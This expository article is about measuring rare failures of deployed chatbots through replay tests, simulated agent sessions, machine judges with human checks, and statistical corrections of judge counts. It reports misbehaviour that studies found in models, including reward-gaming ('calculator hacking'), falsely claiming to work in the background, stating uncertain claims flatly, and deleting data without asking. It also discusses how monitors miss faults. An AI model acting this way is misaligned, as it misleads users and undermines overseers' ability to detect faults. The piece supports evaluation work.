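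Sample size alone limits how rare a failure the replay test can detect. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a behaviour would still occur 13,000 times a day among 2.6 billion messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. To find such failures, Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling that includes more of the risky conversations. OpenAI describes the replay test as a supplement to red-teaming and other targeted tests.

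The team also searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 after release for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. It assumed that an automatic search would detect any new kind that occurred at least ten times. Misbehaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would appear about 20 times on average, and would almost certainly appear at least ten times. The search found nothing new, so by this reasoning no unlisted kind was more common than that. On a service with 2.6 billion answers a day, 0.00286% is about 74,000 answers.

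The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about the search. The evidence for that assumption is that the same kind of search, run in retrospect on replayed conversations, would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. But calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study, so it is much easier to find than a behaviour that occurs ten times in 700,000 conversations.

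The study also leaves out a good deal of traffic. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, Enterprise accounts, traffic from outside developers, and any conversation with an attached file. The replay therefore could not reveal, for example, a fault in how the model reads a scanned contract.

Agents are harder to replay than chats because an agent's next step depends on things outside the conversation, such as files on a computer. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They tried this with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's programming agent.

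Another model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, earlier tool responses and read-only network services, and the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. A convincing simulation can still give the wrong failure rates, but OpenAI reports that the rates for GPT-5.4 in simulated and real sessions agreed "just about" within the margin of error.

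The bank Nubank uses a different kind of simulation to screen its AI customer-service agents before customers use them. In the simulated sessions, the agent chose which tools to use, but any tool that would have changed something returned a made-up response. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 sessions ran in under ten minutes and that the screening caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. A hundred sessions are enough to catch a broken release but not a rare fault, and the paper recommends testing with real customers as well.

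### A public version for outside auditors

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. To see what outsiders could do without them, Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which anyone can download. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

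That is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), two members of the same team, studied five OpenAI models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000 answers, the real rate could easily be one or 100. This is accurate enough to separate common faults from rare ones, but not to check a company's claim that it has halved the rate of a fault.

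Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background, as for the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with the average error they give for all the misalignment categories, a factor of 3.6, so they probably averaged the two in different ways. It is still plausible that the agent categories had larger errors, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools. About two-thirds of the conversations they used had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

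OpenAI's graders could read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't. When graders couldn't read it, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of how often a model conceals uncertainty became about three times worse. Sheahan and Carroll also ran the models with the same safety systems that ChatGPT uses. An outside auditor who reaches a model through a developer account may be testing it without some of those systems, in which case the published errors would not apply.

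WildChat may be more useful for comparing companies than for estimating rates, because every model can answer the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge the answers. For 11 of the models, they could compare their ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether this means that everyday chats reveal serious dangers or that both tests mostly detect ordinary mistakes. They also concede that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models, though a different OpenAI judge gave nearly the same ranking.

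No outside group appears to have repeated the replay test and checked its forecasts against a company's private records. The error figures therefore all come from OpenAI's staff, who used the company's own graders on its own models. WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, so it may work better for testing newer OpenAI models than for testing Claude or Gemini. An auditor can run the test on Claude or Gemini today, but only Anthropic or Google could measure how accurate the resulting rates are.

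## Machine judges, with people checking a part

OpenAI could replay more than a million conversations because a language model graded the answers. A machine judge is a language model or classifier that grades answers in place of a person. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on the method, proposed it because collecting human ratings was costly and laborious. In one version, the judge compares two answers to a question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In another, it scores a single answer. A live service usually gives only one answer to each query, so a company monitoring its traffic needs the second version, often with the score reduced to pass or fail.

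The judge typically grades all or much of the traffic, and people read the answers it flags plus a random sample of those it passes. The sample is needed because any faults the judge misses are among the answers it passed. Suppose a service gives 1,000 faulty answers in a day, and one judge flags 990 of them while another flags 200. Reviewers who read only the flagged answers will confirm that most are faulty in both cases, so they cannot tell the good judge from the bad one. The guide *AI Evals* similarly recommends keeping some random sessions in every batch chosen for reading, because a classifier favours the problems it can already detect.

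### Rare faults and false alarms

Suppose a service gives 2.6 billion answers a day and one in 100,000 is faulty, for a total of 26,000 faulty answers. A machine judge that catches 99% of the faulty answers flags 25,740 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the good answers, it adds about 2.6 million false alarms, so only about 1% of the flagged answers are faulty. Reading all the flagged answers would take more than 14,000 reviewers, each reading 180 answers a day.

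A second, stricter judge can recheck the flags before people see them. It has to read only a thousandth of the traffic, so the company can afford a larger model, or let it look things up. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real faults. The number of reviewers then depends on how many false alarms it clears:

| | One judge | Second judge clears 99% of false alarms | Second judge clears 80% of false alarms |
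|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults among the flags | 25,740 | 23,166 | 23,166 |
| False alarms | 2.6 million | 26,000 | 520,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1% | 47% | 4% |
| Reviewers needed to read every flag | 14,600 | 273 | 3,018 |
| Real faults missed | 260 | 2,834 | 2,834 |

The last column may be closer to what happens in practice. When one model wrongly flags an answer, such as a reply to a harmless question about poisons in a detective novel, a second model is more likely than usual to flag it too. The second judge also misses faults that the first one caught, so adding it reduces the number of reviewers needed but lets about 2,600 more faults through each day.

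Reviewers can read just a sample of the flags if the company only wants to know how common the fault is. Fifty-six people could read 10,000 of the first judge's flags in a day and would find about 98 real faults. Scaling that up to all the flags gives an estimate of about 26,000 real faults, give or take 5,000.

Finding out how many faults the judge misses is much harder. If reviewers read 10,000 random answers that the judge passed and find no fault, then by the rule of three the judge could still be missing 780,000 faults a day, and its sensitivity could be as low as 3%. To show that it catches at least half of the faults, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 passed answers without finding a fault, which would take one reviewer nearly 1,700 days. A random sample is therefore a good check on common faults but a poor one on rare faults. To check for those, the company has to plant examples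 and count how many the judge flags.

Measuring a judge's false-alarm rate also requires many examples. *AI Evals* suggests testing a judge on 30 to 50 good answers and as many bad ones. That is reasonable for a small product, but a judge that wrongly flags none of 50 good answers could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 6%. On 2.6 billion answers a day, that would be about 150 million false alarms. To support a rate of 0.1%, the judge would have to pass 3,000 good answers in a row.

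### Correcting the judge's count

A judge's errors need not spoil its estimate of the failure rate if the auditor knows how often it makes them. Let p be the true failure rate, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. The share of answers that it flags is

g = s × p + f × (1 − p)

The first term counts the faulty answers it catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for p gives

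p = (g − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for machine judges. Suppose people have labelled a sample of answers and found that the judge catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 4% of good answers. If it flags 7.8% of the traffic, the estimated failure rate is

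(0.078 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) = 5%

so the raw count was more than half as large again as the true rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula becomes unstable when s and f are close together. If the judge catches only 10% of faults and wrongly flags 4% of good answers, the denominator is 0.06. An error of one percentage point in the measured false-alarm rate moves the estimate by about 16 points.

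Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different route that never uses the judge's sensitivity. The auditor draws a random sample, has people label it, and compares their labels with the judge's verdicts on the same answers. Suppose the judge flags 160 of 2,000 sampled answers (8.0%) and people find faults in 104 (5.2%). The judge's count is 2.8 points too high on the sample, so she subtracts 2.8 points from its count on all the traffic:

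7.8% − 2.8% = 5.0%

If the judge has graded far more answers than people have, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(v / n)

where n is the number of labelled answers and v is the variance of the difference between the judge's verdict and the human label. A judge that seldom errs makes v small and the interval narrow. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a poor judge merely fails to narrow the interval and does not bias the result. This holds only if nobody has tuned the judge on the same labelled answers.

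A poor judge can even widen the interval. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge a weight, chosen from the data, between zero (ignoring it) and one (relying on it fully). With a weight of one half, the auditor in the example would start from the human estimate of 5.2% and add half the difference between the judge's rates on all traffic and on the sample, giving 5.2% + 0.5 × (7.8% − 8.0%) = 5.1%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a variant that replaces each verdict with the share of faulty answers that people found among answers with the same verdict, then corrects for any remaining error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports that, for pass or fail verdicts, a method of this kind is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples.

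How much any of this helps depends on the judge. The table gives the margin of error around a failure rate of 5% when people label 2,000 random answers and the judge grades millions:

| Method | Judge with 80% sensitivity and 4% false alarms | Judge with 95% sensitivity and 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.96 points | 0.96 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.22 points | 0.39 points |
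| Prediction-powered inference | 0.95 points | 0.37 points |
| PPI++ | 0.75 points | 0.36 points |

An auditor who used the Rogan–Gladen formula with the weaker judge would have done better by counting only the faults that people found. With the stronger judge, PPI++ makes 2,000 labels as informative as about 14,000 would be without it.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, found the same split in real data. They used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often each of six models won. GPT-4.1-mini's raw verdicts gave biased win rates for all six, and the Rogan–Gladen correction removed nearly all of the bias. But none of the seven judges they tested would have given a more precise estimate than the human votes alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini did give a more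 precise estimate than human labels alone.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove more generally, in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The weaker judge in the table is about as accurate as the chatbot (its verdicts are right 95.2% of the time, and the chatbot's answers 95%), and it saves 38% of the labels. In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues saw savings of more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This is a problem for a company about to release its best model, because it may have no better model to use as the judge.

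### Labels for unusual queries

A correction carries over from one set of answers to another only if the judge errs in the same way on both. Suppose the auditor labels her 2,000 answers in June and the failure rate doubles to 10% in July. The judge still has 80% sensitivity and a 4% false alarm rate, so it now flags 11.6% of the traffic. The Rogan–Gladen formula correctly gives 10%. Prediction-powered inference with the June labels still subtracts 2.8 points and gives 8.8%. Lee and colleagues show that this holds in general, and recommend the Rogan–Gladen formula for that reason.

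New kinds of query can also change the judge's error rates, and then the older formula fails too. In one language, for example, the chatbot might give faulty answers 10% of the time while the judge catches only 40% of them. If the judge flags 7.6% of all answers, the formula with the usual error rates gives an estimate of 4.7% faulty, less than half the true figure.

Fresh labels from a random sample of all traffic would keep the overall estimate right, but if a language makes up 0.1% of the traffic, only about two of 2,000 labels will be for answers in it. Measuring a judge's sensitivity also requires faulty answers. At a failure rate of 5%, people must read about 2,000 answers in that language to collect 100 faulty ones. For a fault that affects one answer in 100,000, they would have to read about 10 million.

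*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used a model to judge whether pairs of review comments made similar points. On labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others, and the researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. But the labelled set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so the researchers had to assume that the model's error rates were the same for those. They call this "a plausible but untested assumption". The rates were also uncertain. If the model had judged 5% of pairs similar, the correction would have given a true share of 2.2%. If it had also wrongly accepted five labelled pairs instead of three, the correction would have given a negative number.

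Specialist labels are the most expensive, and the specialists may not stay available. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, singles out clinical text as a case where each label needs an expert. *EuroExec* (2026), which had specialists assess models' answers to executive decision tasks, warns that extending the test to newer models becomes harder as an organisation loses access to those specialists.

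The human labels also contain errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that an auditor who treats them as the truth measures the judge's agreement with her reviewers rather than its accuracy. If her reviewers miss 40% of faults and the judge misses exactly the same ones, the judge's measured sensitivity will be 100% when it is really 60%. The paper gives a correction for known human error rates, but it assumes that people and the judge make mistakes independently. A confident, well-written wrong answer could easily break that assumption.

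### How well judges agree with people

Companies often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, but as with two human reviewers, high agreement means little when faults are rare. Dorner and colleagues show that when the true failure rate is 5%, a judge with 95% agreement could report any rate from 0 to 10%. They also had Meta's Llama-3 70B judge the ten leading models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. It answered 79% of the questions correctly itself, but the ranking based on its verdicts was very different from the true one.

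It is well documented that machine judges tend to favour an answer because of its place in the list, because it is long, or because the same model wrote it. *EuroExec* tested one leading model as a judge of executive decisions and reports that it behaved as earlier studies of bias had described, but acknowledges that one model on one kind of task is limited evidence. For monitoring, a tendency to approve bad answers matters more. *Beyond consensus* (Suryaansh Jain and others, 2025) found that judges recognised less than 25% of bad outputs. Ryo Kamoi and others (2024) had also found that GPT-4 and Claude detected far fewer errors than people did.

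Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a judge in their own company's product, an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate was supposed to fail bad conversations. It failed none of 100 simulated conversations of five to nine user messages each, but an analyst who read every transcript confirmed 23 separate defects. In an overlapping batch, the gate had caught two of nine recurring problems.

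The gate and the scoring form were more at fault than the judge. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of these notes led to a failure, because the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The scoring form had categories for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, but none for safety or for keeping track of an order. In one conversation, the customer discovered a dairy allergy partway through, then confirmed an order that might contain dairy. The judge logged this under tone of voice, as it did with 113 of 114 notes about confirmations or the contents of the basket.

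That result is partly encouraging, because a company can add a category and connect a gate in an afternoon. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often the notes were wrong, and notes on 57% of conversations might have been more than the reviewers could handle. The judge also did worse on faults that depend on several messages, such as an item in the basket that the customer never ordered, than on faults visible in one reply. The simulated customers were deliberately difficult, so the exact rates would differ in ordinary use.

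No formula could have corrected the gate's count. If a gate flags nothing, there is nothing to scale up, and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or less whatever the true rate is. Human review of the same product also had limits. When two people independently read 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, but only 8 conversations were on both lists.

### Sorting messages that nobody reads

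A machine judge can examine conversations that people should not read. Chatterji and colleagues used models to classify ChatGPT messages, giving them each message along with up to ten earlier ones. The researchers' software did not display the text, which made accidental reading less likely.

Without reading private messages, the team could not check the categories against them either. It compared the models with human annotators on 149 messages from WildChat, the public collection. The usual measure here is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement that chance would produce and 1 for perfect agreement:

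| What the model had to decide | Agreement between two people | Agreement between the model and most people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a message is related to work | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Whether the user is asking, doing or expressing something | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Topic of the message | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Whether the user seems satisfied | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The model agreed with the majority better than two people agreed with each other on the first three questions, partly because a majority of three is a steadier standard than one person. Neither people nor the model did much better than chance on satisfaction, the closest of the four to a judgement of quality. The annotators didn't see the chatbot's answers, which were often long and could need an expert to assess.

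Chatterji and colleagues also compared the classifier's satisfaction ratings with about 60,000 cases in which users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The classifier was 9.5 times as likely to rate a message good as bad after a thumbs-up, and about equally likely to give either rating after a thumbs-down. It therefore missed at least half of the cases in which users had said they were unhappy, which makes it good enough to follow a trend but not to pick out bad answers.

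Anthropic's Clio system also sorts private conversations by machine, but its researchers had people check 100 flagged conversations and 100 random ones. This is the same combination of flagged and random cases, on a very small scale. Human review also brings back some of the privacy loss. If people read every flag in the example at the start, they would open 2.6 million conversations a day, 99% of them for no good reason. Using a second judge or reading only a sample of the flags would keep most of those conversations private and save reviewers time.

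### Looking for faults nobody has listed

Machine judges that work from a list of faults can miss faults that aren't on it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way for OpenAI to search for these. A model looks through past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, then assesses whether the chatbot did something wrong that might explain the change. Other models group the results into themes for researchers. The judges don't need a list of faults because they use the user's reaction to decide where to look.

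Some of the problems found would be hard to plan a test for. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT supplied one that deleted entire rows, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The code worked as written, so the fault became clear only when the user complained that the data had gone. Another user waited for hours while ChatGPT repeatedly promised to finish work in the background, which it could not do. A third user felt a strong earthquake, and ChatGPT kept insisting on a different one elsewhere.

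According to Sheahan, conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. This is a modest signal. If the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, those conversations would contain only about 10% of all violations. The rest would be in conversations where the user stayed content, perhaps because the answer was wrong but convincing. The method also depends on the user being the person harmed. ChatGPT once polished a message asking someone for a gift card, in what looked like a romance scam. The search found this case only because the message itself expressed distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

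Sheahan reports that newer models made better judges. GPT-5 found more of the real problems than OpenAI's older o3 and o1 models, with fewer false alarms per problem found, and its severity ratings were closer to those of human experts. But the test set contained a higher share of bad behaviour than ordinary traffic, which makes any judge's flags look more reliable than they would be in use. For example, if a judge flags 80% of faulty conversations and 20% of good ones, four in five of its flags are correct when half the conversations are faulty, but only about one in 25 when 1% are faulty. The results also come from OpenAI's account of its own system, which gives little detail on how the experts labelled the conversations.

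### Shared blind spots

A judge may have learned the same false facts as the model it grades, particularly if one company trained both on similar data. It would then accept the model's wrong answers. Judges also mark correct answers wrong. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that grades answers by comparing them with its own, and models that are right wherever the judge is right and sometimes where it is wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong, so in a test with two possible answers per question, it ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of accuracy.

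*AI Evals* says it is usually fine to use the same model to write answers and to judge them, because judging one narrow fault is a different task from writing the answer, and comparing the model's judgments with human labels will show whether it works. This is persuasive for faults that people have labelled, but the comparison offers no protection against a fault that neither the reviewers nor the model can recognise. Using a different company's model may not help much if both learned from the same web pages. A judge that can look up sources or run code is probably a better safeguard, because it has evidence beyond what the chatbot already knows.

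Some faults hardly show in the answer, such as when a model is unsure of a claim in its private reasoning but states it flatly to the user. OpenAI's forecasts of this fault from public chats were much worse when the judge could not read the reasoning. Today's models mostly reason in text that people and other models can follow, but training that rewards only a correct final answer does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. Nobody knows yet how much of it will stay readable. A company can measure how much it depends on the reasoning by giving a judge the same confirmed faults with and without the reasoning and comparing how many it catches.
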